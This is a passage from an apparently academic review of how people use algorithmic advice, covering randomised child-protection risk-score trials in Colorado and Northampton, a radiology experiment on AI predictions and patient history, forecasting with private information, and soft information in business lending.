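If these averages cover all six cases and the errors did not lower scores in the three with sound advice, reasoning scores fell by about 28 points in the three with flawed advice. This estimate includes physicians who were offered the flawed advice but never looked at it, so the effect on those who did look was probably larger. GPT-4o's age matters less than usual here because the experimenters wrote the errors themselves.

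Both experiments compare wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice. Suppose a radiologist is right 80% of the time with correct suggestions, 60% with no suggestions and 20% with wrong ones. The experiment would record a fall of 60 points, but wrong advice would reduce her unaided accuracy by only 40. The other 20 points are the improvement she would have gained from correct advice. To measure the two effects separately, the experimenter needs some cases without advice.

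### Are planted errors like real ones?

The AI advice in these experiments was wrong far more often than a good tool's would be. Thirty per cent of the later mammogram suggestions were wrong, as was half of the advice in the flawed arm of the physicians' trial. The total harm in the experiments therefore overstates what a good tool would cause in practice. If a real tool erred in 5% of cases and each error reduced the very experienced radiologists' accuracy by the same 37 percentage points, wrong advice would add about two incorrect ratings per 100 mammograms, compared with 11 at the experiment's error rate.

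The 37 points might change too. Someone who catches several errors in an afternoon may start checking everything, so frequent errors could make people look more careful than they are at work. A radiologist who hasn't seen a mistake in months may have stopped looking. Obvious errors could have the same effect, since an experimenter may put a glaring error on an easy case, whereas a real model may fail on a scan that would also confuse the radiologist. But the experiments may also make people look worse than they are, because a physician with a written case can't examine the patient or ask another question, while the Allegheny screeners could check a family's records.

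Natural faults avoid this artificiality, but researchers can't schedule them, and no county could ethically show screeners wrong scores about real children deliberately. Bad inputs may not be rare. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, interviewed 74 people involved in US pretrial decisions, and one manager said her state had told counties to fill in the software's fields however made most sense to them. But if counties disagree about which crimes count as violent, there is no agreed correct score to compare with the one the judge saw. Researchers need a fault that left a record of the wrong score and enough data to calculate the right one.

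Even then, the fault may produce few of the errors researchers want to study. Allegheny's fault produced 41 mistaken flags in 17 months, whereas the mammogram experiment gave 27 radiologists 12 wrong suggestions each, for a total of 324 readings with wrong advice.

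## Two child-protection trials: access to a score, and what workers did with it

The faulty scores in Allegheny County suggested that screeners did not simply copy the tool, but that evidence couldn't show whether having a score made children safer. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) tested this with a randomised trial in a large Colorado county, where child-protection workers could see a similar score for some families but not for others. Hospital records later showed fewer injuries among children whose score was available, yet workers did not investigate high-scoring children any more often when they could see the score.

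### A score without advice

Each weekday morning, teams of about five social workers reviewed the reports that had arrived since the last meeting. One worker read out the allegation, others looked up the family's history and another took notes. The team then talked until everyone agreed on whether to send an investigator. About 30% of the reports in the trial led to an investigation.

The tool estimated the chance that the county would remove a child from home within two years and displayed it as a score from 1 to 20. A chart on the same screen showed that a score of 1 meant a chance of under 0.5%, a score of 15 meant 14% and a score of 20 meant 48%. If a report named several children, the highest score appeared most prominently. The tool made no recommendation for teams to override.

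The model relied mainly on the family's earlier contact with child protection. Workers could already look up nearly all of this, and they also heard the new allegation, which the model never received. So the score summarized records they could already see, and any advantage they had over the model came from the allegation and how they interpreted it.

The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022. Software randomly assigned each household the first time it appeared, and the household kept its assignment if someone reported it again. In the control group, the screen showed no score and the team wrote "No Score" in its notes.

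Each of the trial's 4,681 cases is a child. The children came from 2,832 reports, and a team normally made one decision for all the children in a home. Two siblings therefore provide less evidence than two unrelated children, so Grimon and Mills calculate their margins of error by household.

Teams wrote down the score in 73% of cases where it was available. That is a minimum, since some teams may have looked without writing it down. The access effect includes cases in which the team never looked. If access made no difference in those, the effect of actually consulting the score is larger:

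*effect of consulting the score = access effect ÷ share of teams that consulted it*

### Fewer injuries, the same number of investigations

Grimon and Mills measured harm with hospital records from across the state, which come from people who had no part in the screening decision. Child-protection agencies usually judge themselves by their own records, such as later reports about the same child, but those records depend on who is watching the family and on what the agency decides. Grimon and Mills counted six kinds of hospital visit that research has linked to abuse or neglect. They started counting 30 days after the report so that medical checks prompted by an investigation would not count as harm.

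The last column gives the probability of a difference at least this large if access had no effect:

| Visits per child | Score hidden | Change when available | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority admissions | 0.543 | −13% | 0.11 |
| Injuries | 0.166 | −21% | 0.07 |
| Avoidable emergency visits | 0.137 | −12% | 0.34 |
| Exposure to drugs or alcohol | 0.079 | −44% | 0.06 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.14 |
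| Confirmed maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | 0.59 |

All six measures fell, but none of the changes is conclusive alone. An index of harm that weights the six equally fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Dividing that by 0.73 gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations for cases in which the team consulted the score. For comparison, the index was 0.46 standard deviations higher for children the county placed in foster care during the trial than for other children.

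Much of the improvement came from the worst cases. In the control group, 1.5% of children were in the top 1% of the whole sample for harm, compared with about 0.6% when the score was available, a difference of roughly 20 children. Grimon and Mills had not planned this analysis in advance, so its result deserves more caution than the result for the index.

The January 2025 draft of Grimon and Mills's *Better Together?* (2025) put the fall in injuries at 29%, and the current version puts it at 21%. The current version excludes 544 children whom an earlier draft had included, because they went to overflow meetings where nobody used the tool. Excluding children who could not have benefited should normally raise the estimate, so this doesn't obviously explain the lower figure. Both figures are well within the 90% confidence interval, which runs from a fall of about 2% to one of about 39%.

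The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their plans for experiments, lists many possible outcomes. Grimon and Mills added the details of the hospital outcomes in September 2022, after the trial had ended but while they were still preparing to receive the data. They did not specify how they would combine these outcomes into an index. Other reasonable ways of combining them give p-values from about 0.045 to 0.10, so the evidence for less harm is moderate and doesn't depend entirely on one choice of index.

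The county's own records show no clear change in later reports or removals. Later reports from police fell by 12.5% and those from educators rose by 7.6%, but either change could be due to chance. Hospital records could also be misleading if families avoided hospitals for fear of another investigation, but the total number of visits barely changed, which suggests that they didn't.

### An effect that agreement would miss

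The score did not change how many children the teams investigated or make them focus on children with high scores. In both groups, teams investigated about the same share of children at every level of risk.

To calculate an agreement rate, an auditor would first have to invent a recommendation, such as "investigate the 30% of children with the highest scores". These invented figures show what could happen with 1,000 children in each group, 100 of whom are in serious danger:

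| | Score hidden | Score available |
|---|---|---|
| High-scoring children investigated | 90 of 300 | 90 of 300 |
| Low-scoring children investigated | 210 of 700 | 210 of 700 |
| Agreement with the invented rule | 58% | 58% |
| Children in danger investigated | 35 of 100 | 60 of 100 |

With the score, teams investigate 25 more children who are in danger and 25 fewer who are safe. At least 50 decisions have changed, but agreement stays at 58%. Splitting the cases by type showed that effects were similarly cancelling out for the judge who resisted advice in drug cases, but splitting these cases by score does not show the changes here. The auditor would need to know which children were in danger to detect them.

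To compare how much danger the investigated children in each group were in, Grimon and Mills look at the children whom the teams chose not to investigate. Because the county didn't investigate these children, what happened to them mostly reflects the danger they were already in. Random assignment made the two groups comparable, so if the uninvestigated children turn out safer in one group, its investigated children must have been in more danger.

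The harm index of uninvestigated children was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the score was available, a difference that falls just short of the usual 5% threshold for significance. There were about 70 uninvestigated children for every 30 investigated, so we can estimate how much more danger the investigated ones were in:

*0.06 × 70 ÷ 30 = 0.14 standard deviations*

This avoids the selective-labels problem because it uses only children whose outcomes without an investigation are known. But it assumes that the score didn't improve the other help these families received, such as voluntary services. Grimon and Mills find little sign that such help changed enough to explain the result.

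Two other results support this. Investigators, who normally didn't see the score, found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the teams had access to it, compared with 6% when the teams didn't. The teams also couldn't see children's earlier hospital visits. Among children with scores of 16 or more, teams without the score tended to investigate those with fewer worrying hospital visits in the previous six months. Teams with the score didn't show this tendency, but they didn't favour children with more visits either.

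The investigation rate did change for one small group, Black children with below-median scores. When workers didn't have the score, these children were more likely to be investigated than other low-scoring children, by 43 percentage points in the main regression and 60 in the paper's text. In the regression, access to the score appears to have almost closed this gap. But the trial included only 170 Black children, so the size of the change is very uncertain.

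### Risk is not the same as benefit

It seems strange that a score that predicts harm could improve decisions without leading to more investigations of high-scoring children. Part of the explanation may be that a child's risk differs from the benefit of investigating. Risk is the chance of harm if nobody investigates, while the benefit is how much an investigation would reduce that chance:

| | Chance of harm without an investigation | Chance with one | Benefit |
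|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40% | 38% | 2 points |
| Ben | 15% | 5% | 10 points |

A team that ranks children by risk would visit Ana first. But if an investigator saw her family last month and the county is already helping them, another visit may add little. Ben's family may have no history, but his teacher has just noticed bruises. If the team can visit only one child, visiting Ben prevents more harm.

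Colorado had many children like Ana. In the previous year, the county had investigated 30% of the children with the highest score, and many high-scoring children already had an open case. The law also limits what a team can do with a score. The team can't investigate a family with a long history if the new allegation doesn't amount to abuse or neglect, and it must investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family has no history.

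The fall in harm suggests that investigations helped some children more than others. If they helped every child equally, changing which children were investigated would leave total harm unchanged. Harm fell while the number of investigations stayed the same, so if better choices explain the fall, investigations did more good for the children whom teams chose with the score than for those they would have chosen without it. The trial can't show whether teams considered who would benefit or simply became better at spotting children in danger, whom investigations may help more.

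### What the discussion notes reveal

Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history, so they could focus more on the current allegation. To test this, they analysed the notes that teams took during meetings, which might show whether the score made people think harder about soft information.

The researchers first used software that sorts text into topics, and it found 131 topics in the notes on about 11,000 reports. A second model then used these topics to predict whether the team had access to the score. Given one set of notes from each group, it would correctly identify the set written with access to the score about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The discussions therefore differed only slightly. Teams also wrote down the score in one group and "No Score" in the other, so the test is convincing only if the model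 isn't picking up traces of these entries.

They also counted words related to two themes:

- **Family structure.** Notes mentioned siblings, other children or custody in 59% of control cases, and access to the score raised this by 4.1 percentage points (p = 0.06).
- **Time.** Notes used words such as "new", "prior" or "immediate" in 65% of control cases, and access raised this by 4.3 points (p = 0.04).

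Grimon and Mills interpret both changes as a shift of attention to information that complements the score. They may be right, but there are other possible explanations. The tool displayed a score for every child in the report, which could itself have prompted note-takers to write about "other children". The time words include "history" and "previous", and the score summarises a family's history, so a worker who wrote "many prior reports" might have been explaining the score rather than looking beyond it. In the registry entry, Grimon and Mills said they were particularly interested in whether the tool made workers more sensitive to the severity of the current allegation, as shown, for example, by words suggesting an injury. That would have tested their explanation more directly than words about siblings or time.

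Notes also leave out most of what people say. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) instead used verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. Workers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm gave too much weight to the past and didn't account for the context. They rarely changed a decision to match the score.

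These transcripts show that workers believed they had soft information, but not that it was accurate. Wildeman describes workers as rationalising the differences between their decisions and the scores, and people can find reasons for a decision they have already made. Colorado's notes have the same limitation. The hospital records provide the evidence that workers' knowledge was useful, while the notes only weakly indicate what that knowledge was.

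The pattern across cases somewhat better supports the idea that the score saved effort. If it did, it should have helped most with difficult decisions. Grimon and Mills identified difficult cases in three ways: notes that expressed uncertainty, discussions of at least 15 minutes, and children with a recent hospital visit of a kind linked to maltreatment. On each measure, almost all of the reduction in harm came from the difficult cases. For example, harm fell by about 0.1 standard deviations in the uncertain cases, which made up about half the sample, and did not fall in the rest.

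However, children in difficult cases also suffered more harm in the control group, so there was more harm to prevent. Uncertainty and discussion length are awkward measures of difficulty because teams had seen the score before they wrote the notes or finished talking. This is less worrying because neither uncertainty nor long discussions became more or less common when the score was available. The third measure, a recent hospital visit, avoids the problem because the visit happened before the report.

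Looking up a score may have helped mainly by reminding teams to think about the family's history, whatever the score was. In 11% of the cases assigned to the score, teams tried to look it up but couldn't, and the children in those cases did no better than the control group. This suggests that trying to look up the score wasn't enough, but there were too few such cases to be sure. A trial that showed some teams a reminder to check the family's history instead of a score would provide better evidence.

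### Would the score have done better alone?

The trial had no group in which the algorithm made the decisions, since the law wouldn't have allowed it. Grimon and Mills estimate what would have happened by imagining a rule that investigates the 30% of children with the highest scores. They apply it to the control group, where each child falls into one of four categories:

| | Algorithm would investigate | Algorithm would not investigate |
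|---|---|---|
| Team investigated | Use the recorded harm | Use the recorded harm, as if leaving the child alone would have been no worse |
| Team did not investigate | Subtract an assumed benefit from the recorded harm | Use the recorded harm |

As in Dane County, the comparison depends only on the disagreements, and here their outcomes have to be assumed. In the top right category, the assumption is that the investigations the algorithm would have skipped were useless, which favours the algorithm. In the bottom left, Grimon and Mills try a range of benefits. Since teams investigated about 30% of children at every score, we estimate that they and the algorithm would have disagreed in about 42% of cases, so the assumptions matter a great deal.

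Even with this favourable treatment, the algorithm alone does slightly worse than teams with the score as long as an investigation reduces harm by less than one standard deviation. Any realistic benefit would be below that threshold, which is twice the gap between children in foster care and other children. But the difference in performance is not statistically significant. The result gives some support to complementarity, but not enough to establish the paper's claim that people with the algorithm "outperformed either party on its own".

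The calculation also assumes that an investigation benefits every child equally, except that harm, measured in hospital visits, can't fall below zero. It therefore allows for only some of the differences in benefit that may explain the trial's main result. If an investigation does little for high-scoring children whom the county already knows well, the algorithm alone would do worse than calculated.

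The second exercise tests whether teams should have relied on the score a little more, as they would if the county made investigation the default above some threshold. Such a rule would first affect children with a score of 20 whom teams had chosen not to investigate. When teams couldn't see the score, these children later had a harm index almost 0.6 standard deviations above average, compared with only about 0.1 when teams could see it. Teams without the score were therefore missing some children who were in danger.

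A rule requiring investigation might therefore have helped before the tool was introduced, but would have added little once teams could use the score freely. The drop is based on few children (p = 0.07). It also measures their level of harm, so it can't show how much of that harm an investigation would have prevented.

Grimon and Mills also calculate that following the algorithm alone would have led to investigations of more Hispanic and low-income children than the teams investigated. This calculation requires no assumption about benefits, because it counts decisions instead of outcomes.

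### Northampton: more action for the highest scores

Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, found a different pattern in Northampton County, Pennsylvania. Their randomised trial covered 4,752 child referrals over 14 months and tested the effect of giving supervisors a risk score alongside the standard case records. Access to the score increased foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. It also reduced later reports of maltreatment. The researchers found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities.

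An agreement rate would probably have picked up this effect, because supervisors did more for exactly the children whom the score singled out. The two trials differ in several other ways:

| | Colorado | Northampton |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | 4,681 children | 4,752 child referrals |
| Decision | Whether to investigate a report | Which cases need closer scrutiny |
| Who decides | A team of about five | A supervisor |
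| What they see | Score from 1 to 20 for removal within two years | Risk score with the case records |
| Effect at high scores | No more investigations | More placements and services |
| Later outcomes | Less harm in hospital records, no clear change in reports | Fewer reports |

The tools in the two trials had the same developer. The Centre for Social Data Analytics in New Zealand developed the Colorado tool and announced in *CSDA contracted to build decision aid tool for Northampton County, PA* (2021) that it would build Northampton's as well.

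The stage of the decision could explain much of the contrast. Colorado's teams had to decide whether an allegation justified any investigation, which depends heavily on the allegation itself. Decisions about placements and services come later, when the county knows more about the current danger and has to decide how much to do about it. A family's long-term risk may matter more then. But Northampton's supervisors may have seen the score before that later stage. The Valley Ledger's *Centre for Social Data Analytics to develop a Decision Aid Tool* describes it as a call-screening tool, whereas Baron and colleagues say their evidence comes from child-protection investigations.

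Whether a team or a single supervisor decides may also matter. In a Colorado meeting, any of the five workers could point out that a high-scoring family had improved, and the decision had to be unanimous. A supervisor deciding alone might give the score more weight, or worry more about having ignored it if something went wrong. Colorado's data don't allow a comparison because teams made all the decisions. The score may have reduced harm more when teams were larger, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

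The information displayed is a less convincing explanation. The Valley Ledger reports that Northampton's score predicts a family's long-term involvement with child welfare, a broader outcome than removal within two years. Supervisors might have found this more useful when planning services. But the training could matter as much as the score, because Colorado's workers had practised on examples designed to stop them from deciding on the score alone.

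The two trials may have differed less than their choice of outcomes suggests. Only 3.5% of children in Colorado's control group went into foster care, so the trial could easily have missed a change in that rate. Its results are compatible with anything from a third fewer removals to about half more. The evidence for a difference between the trials is stronger for investigations, where high-scoring children in Colorado clearly did not receive much more attention.

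The fall in later reports in Northampton is also hard to compare with the hospital results in Colorado. Children may have been safer, but some of the fall might have come directly from the extra foster placements, because a child in foster care no longer lives with the parents whom callers would have reported. Hospital records for the Northampton children would help show whether harm fell too.

A third study gives some support to the explanations based on the stage and the team. Haim and Vaithianathan's *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (2026) studied another large county in the western United States where teams decided which reports to investigate. The county's software could display a score from 1 to 20 in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Access to the score led teams to investigate fewer low-risk reports, though this effect faded over time.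 It had no effect on higher-risk reports, so, as in Colorado, high scores did not lead to more investigations. But both counties used teams at the screening stage, so comparing them can't show whether the stage or the team was responsible.

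## Radiologists with and without the patient's history

The Colorado trial couldn't measure how much the new allegation helped the teams decide, because all of them heard it. A direct test would have required withholding the allegation from some teams, and no county could allow that. Researchers can withhold any information from radiologists reading old X-rays, because no patient is waiting for the result.

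Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford's hospitals. They used a factorial design, meaning they independently varied whether the radiologist saw an AI's prediction and whether she saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not use.

### Four versions of the same case

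The AI was CheXpert, an algorithm from 2019 trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It gave a probability for each possible finding, such as a 40% chance of airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lungs), but no advice. The history contained the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. It can resolve ambiguities in the image. For example, a cloudy area may be pus from pneumonia or blood from a cancer, and cancer is more likely if the patient has no cough.

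Much of this history is hard information that a later model could use. The AI in the experiment lacked it because privacy law makes patient records laborious to prepare for training. So the experiment tests information that this model lacked, rather than information that only a person at the bedside could notice.

Each radiologist read some cases with the X-ray alone, some with the history, some with the AI's prediction and some with both. For each finding, she gave a probability and, unless she had ruled the finding out, said whether she would recommend treatment or follow-up.

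Agarwal and colleagues defined the right answer by having five experienced chest radiologists from Mount Sinai read every X-ray with the patient's history. A finding counted as present if the average of their probabilities was above 50%. This avoids selective labels, because every patient gets an answer whatever the original doctor decided, but it also means that "accuracy" here is agreement with those five radiologists.

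The table shows the average distance between the radiologist's probability and two other numbers, calculated from the paper's estimates for its two main findings. If she gave a finding a 20% probability and the experts judged it absent, her distance from the experts was 0.20.

| Shown with the X-ray | Distance from the experts' answer | Distance from the AI's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 0.226 | 0.212 |
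| History | 0.217 | 0.211 |
| AI prediction | 0.229 | 0.172 |
| History and AI prediction | 0.221 | 0.173 |

The AI clearly influenced the radiologists, moving their probabilities nearly a fifth closer to its own. However, it brought them no closer to the experts. The patient's history moved them 4% closer to the experts and barely changed their distance from the AI.

Field data rarely allow this comparison. A hospital doctor may write a longer note because a patient worries her, so comparing long notes with short ones mixes the value of the note with differences between patients. In Dane County, nobody recorded what the defence lawyer said or withheld it at random. This experiment randomized who saw the history, so the difference between the first two rows measures the history's value. Comparing that difference with the one between the last two rows shows whether the AI made the history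 more or less useful. The two differences are almost identical (0.009 and 0.008), but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out that the AI eliminated the history's benefit.

The benefit of the history is also less certain than the headline result suggests. Agarwal and colleagues repeated the analysis in six other ways, and in three of them the effect was indistinguishable from zero. It was largest when the right answer came from other participants who had seen the history, and it disappeared when the right answer came from participants who had seen only the X-ray. The measured value of private information therefore depends on whether the people who defined the right answer also had it, because radiologists can't get credit for using the history when the right answer was set without it.

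### Why a better predictor did not help

Judged against the five experts' answers, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, so moving their assessments towards its predictions should have helped most of them. It beat fewer than half when the other participants' answers were the standard. Optimally combining each radiologist's reading with the AI's prediction would have beaten 86% of them.

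The flat average combines two opposite effects. Seeing the AI's prediction made radiologists more accurate when the predicted probability of a finding was below 20%, and less accurate when it was in the middle of the range.

Agarwal and colleagues also report that the AI improved the assessments of radiologists who were unsure without it and worsened those of radiologists who were confident that a finding was absent. This is weaker evidence, because the same pattern could appear if radiologists read each X-ray twice without the AI. A very confident first answer tends to be followed by a slightly less confident one, which is usually worse if the first answer was right. Sorting cases by the AI's score avoids this problem, because the score is the same whether or not the radiologist sees it.

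### How far she should move

To say that someone uses a prediction badly, we need to know what using it well would look like. The standard benchmark is Bayes' rule:

*posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio*

The prior odds are the odds the radiologist gives to the patient having the condition before she sees the AI's score. The likelihood ratio is how many times more common that score is among patients with the condition than among patients without it.

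Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 30% chance of pneumonia, or odds of 0.43 (30 to 70). The AI then gives the patient a score received by 60% of patients with pneumonia and 20% of those without it, so the likelihood ratio is 3. Her odds should triple to 1.29, a probability of about 56%.

This calculation assumes that the AI's score is independent of what she has already seen, but her estimate and the score are based on the same image. Suppose her 30% comes from a hazy patch in the left lung, and hazy patches also raise the AI's score. Among patients with a patch like this one, the AI might give the same score to 90% of those with pneumonia and 75% of those without. The ratio is now 1.2, so she should raise her estimate only from 30% to 34%. If the score depended only on the patch, the ratio would be 1 and she shouldn't change her estimate.

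The radiologist may even be right to become less concerned after seeing a score that would be worrying for an average patient. The score may be lower than a patch like this usually produces, which suggests that the AI detected something reassuring elsewhere in the image.

### Underweighting the AI and counting the image twice

To estimate how radiologists actually update, researchers need the same radiologist to read the same X-ray with and without the AI. Most participants (159) never saw a patient twice, so Agarwal and colleagues ran two more versions of the experiment. In one, 33 radiologists at VinMec, a Vietnamese healthcare group, read 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. In the other, 35 radiologists read 50 patients first without the AI and then with it.

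The two-week gap is an attempt to observe both potential decisions. It seems to have worked, because radiologists moved towards a prediction on the screen but not towards one they had seen in an earlier session.

The model fitted to these readings puts a weight on each source of information:

*log posterior odds = b × log likelihood ratio of the AI's score + d × log odds from her own reading*

A radiologist who follows Bayes' rule has *b* and *d* both equal to 1 and uses the likelihood ratio for patients whose X-rays look the way this one looks to her. The estimates differ from this in two ways:

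- **Automation neglect.** The weight on the AI was 0.26, against 0.88 for the radiologist's own reading.
- **Signal dependence neglect.** The model fitted best when it assumed that radiologists used the likelihood ratio for patients in general, as if the AI had looked at something other than the X-ray in front of them.

In the pneumonia example, a radiologist with these weights goes from 30% to 39%. She does so whatever the overlap between her evidence and the AI's, because she always uses the ratio of 3:

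| What the AI's score adds to her own reading | Correct ratio | Where she should end | Where she ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entirely new evidence | 3 | 56% | 39% |
| Mostly the same hazy patch | 1.2 | 34% | 39% |
| A lower score than such a patch usually gets | 0.7 | 23% | 39% |

Underweighting alone can't make her worse off on average. She would move too little but always in the right direction, so any decision she changed would be worth changing. (This is exactly true when *d* is 1, and 0.88 is close.) Neglecting the overlap can make her worse off because it can move her in the wrong direction, as in the last row. In the second row her two mistakes partly cancel, since giving the AI more weight would take her further past 34%. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more could therefore make some of their errors worse.

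This also explains why intermediate scores do harm. Only about 15% of the findings were present, so a 40% score seems to suggest that a finding is more likely than usual, and radiologists raised their estimates when they saw scores between 20% and 60%. Given what they had already seen in the image, they should on average have lowered them. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that in 22.5% of cases, treating the score as independent evidence moves the radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction. Radiologists did worse with the AI than without it in those cases.

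The double counting is better established than the underweighting. Radiologists' stated probabilities don't match real frequencies, so one who says 10% may be right to treat the risk as higher. When Agarwal and colleagues converted the unaided reports into the frequencies they implied, the two weights became almost equal, at 0.60 for the AI and 0.64 for the radiologist's own reading. On those figures, radiologists respond too weakly to both, and only slightly more weakly to the AI. The model in which radiologists ignore the overlap between the AI's information and their own still fitted best. Agarwal and colleagues preregistered the experiment but not this modelling.

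The weights describe a typical radiologist, but individuals varied a good deal. About 48% of participants improved with the AI, and neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would. In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) used the same experiment and found larger gains among radiologists who judged their own ability more accurately.

### When to show the prediction at all

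There is sometimes a reason to hide the AI's prediction from the radiologists in the experiment. There would be none if they followed Bayes' rule, because seeing a prediction would then never make their decisions worse on average. Agarwal and colleagues therefore ask whether, given the AI's score, each case is best left to the AI, given to a radiologist without the prediction, or given to a radiologist with it.

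Whether the AI or a radiologist should decide a case depends on how the cost of a missed diagnosis compares with about $10 of a radiologist's time. If a miss costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If a miss costs enough, radiologists should be involved in about half of the cases, and in most of those they should not see the AI's prediction. Roughly, the AI decides the cases where its prediction is confident, and a radiologist reads the uncertain ones. If radiologists updated ideally on the prediction, they would see it in most of the cases sent to them.

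But hiding the prediction would also give radiologists information. If they received only uncertain cases, they would soon learn that a missing score means a difficult X-ray, and might read it differently from the unaided X-rays in the experiment, which randomized what they saw. This is an example of McLaughlin and Spiess's point that people respond to the whole rule behind an algorithm's output. Agarwal and Moehring studied the design problem with Alexander Wolitzky in a 2025 working paper, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) cites that paper among studies of how the best choice between disclosure, recommendation and automation changes when people respond in biased ways.

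The calculation also treats one finding at a time. An X-ray might have an obvious answer for the heart and an uncertain one for the lungs, and a hospital can't easily send the two questions to different readers.

### Averaging, whatever one knows

A radiologist who ignores the overlap gives the AI's score the same weight in every case. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, find a similar habit in a simpler setting and call it naïve advice weighting. People average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using near-constant weights, whether or not they have information the algorithm lacks.

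Suppose a shop manager always splits the difference between her sales forecast and the algorithm's:

| | Algorithm | Her own forecast | Her final forecast | Best forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She knows a festival is coming | 100 | 160 | 130 | 160 |
| She knows nothing extra | 100 | 140 | 120 | 100 |

She follows the algorithm too closely in the first case, where her weight of advice should be 0, and not closely enough in the second, where it should be 1. Her weight is 0.5 in both. A person's average weight can therefore look sensible even when she is wrong in every case.

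In the first of three experiments, online participants predicted demand for 20 products with access to an algorithm's predictions. They tended to average in this way, which raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%. In the second experiment, participants learned which facts the algorithm used, but not how it used them. This helped them tell when to depart from it and cut their error by 25%. The third experiment was designed to stop the averaging altogether by getting participants to depart from the algorithm only because of their private information, which cut error by 34%. The manager would then start from 100, add 60 for the festival, and make no other change.

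This advice is easier to follow for a festival than for an X-ray. The manager can easily tell that the festival is missing from the algorithm's data, and a radiologist can do the same with a patient's cough. But she can't easily tell how much of what she sees in the image is already reflected in the AI's score. She can't simply leave the image to the AI either, because radiologists' readings in the experiment contained useful information beyond its score. Participants counted the image twice even though Agarwal and colleagues had told them that the AI used only the X-ray.

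### Asking about what the model can't see

*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes that organisations ask people how much to adjust the algorithm's forecast for information they have that the algorithm doesn't use, instead of asking them for a complete forecast. The paper proves, in a simplified model, that this gives more accurate predictions when human judgment contains random error. The intuition is that when people make a complete forecast, their errors can affect every part of the prediction, including the parts the algorithm already handles well.

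The question also records more than an ordinary override, which shows only that the manager chose 160 over 100. An adjustment of +60 shows how much she thought her private information should raise the figure, and the shop can later check that estimate against its sales.

A milder approach is to remind people that such information exists. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2023) tested this in an online experiment that prompted participants to consider relevant facts unavailable to the model. The prompts changed how people combined those facts with the model's output but did not necessarily improve their predictions, and the effects varied with what people already knew about the subject. A reminder may make people depart from the model more often without helping them judge how far to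 depart from it.

### Past cases and live patients

The radiologists knew they were reading old X-rays for a study. Their answers could not affect anyone's treatment or get them sued. They also entered probabilities on a slider instead of writing a report, and made follow-up decisions that the treating doctor normally makes.

In other ways the work was familiar. Most participants came from companies that read scans remotely for US hospitals, and the interface resembled the software they normally use. They were about as accurate as the Stanford radiologists who had read the same X-rays in clinical practice. Offering some participants a $120 bonus for accuracy made no detectable difference. So carelessness probably doesn't explain the results.

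Liability is harder to dismiss. A radiologist who fears a lawsuit might accept an AI's warning but be reluctant to drop a finding because of the AI's estimate. Agarwal and colleagues tested one version of this, in which radiologists report the higher of their own probability and the AI's. This didn't match the results, because radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that a finding was absent. But missing a real disease had no consequences in the study.

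The experiment also gave participants little time to learn. They saw 50 example X-rays with the AI's predictions, and most then read X-rays from 60 patients. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI that detects blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first and 12% by the second year.

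If those radiologists were learning what the AI was good at, the low weight of 0.26 may partly reflect unfamiliarity, and experience might correct it. But each radiologist's monthly workload nearly doubled over the period, and some may have stopped overriding the AI because they were busy, so we can't tell from override rates whether they were learning. Patient mortality didn't change, which is reassuring but is weak evidence about individual diagnoses.

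Goldsmith-Pinkham also looks at what happened after some of the overrides. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the AI had not found, radiologist and AI agreed that there was no clot in 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days. Some of the original diagnoses may have been false alarms, and others may have been real clots that treatment cleared. The figure excludes patients who had no second scan.

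## Business lenders: granting discretion and recording soft information

Researchers could give radiologists a patient's history or withhold it because somebody had written it down, but loan officers often don't record what they learn on the phone. Such information matters in finance because a small firm may have few financial records, and a lender who knows the owner may judge the firm better than a formula can.

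The usual definition of soft information in finance comes from Liberti and Petersen, among others. *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* (Liu, 2020) summarises it as information that depends on its context and that nobody can verify or pass on without losing some of its meaning. A borrower's income is the same number whoever reads it, but if an officer writes that the borrower was "evasive" about his income, a colleague reading the file doesn't know what the borrower said or how he said it. A lender could ask officers to score their impressions and feed the scores to a model, but Liu points out that an officer would still have to hold the conversation, and that two officers might score the same conversation differently.

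Since researchers can't see soft information directly, they look for something that tends to accompany it. Liu, in slides on *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, a study of a small-business lender, lists the usual stand-ins:

- **Distance to the borrower.** An officer across town can visit the shop and hear what the neighbours think of the owner, while an officer 500 miles away probably can't.
- **Levels of hierarchy.** An impression loses meaning each time someone passes it up to a manager, so a decision made several levels above the officer probably uses less of it.
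- **Keywords in files.** Researchers count words in officers' internal reports that suggest a judgement or a personal impression.
- **The unexplained part of a decision.** Researchers predict the decision from the hard information and treat what is left over as soft.

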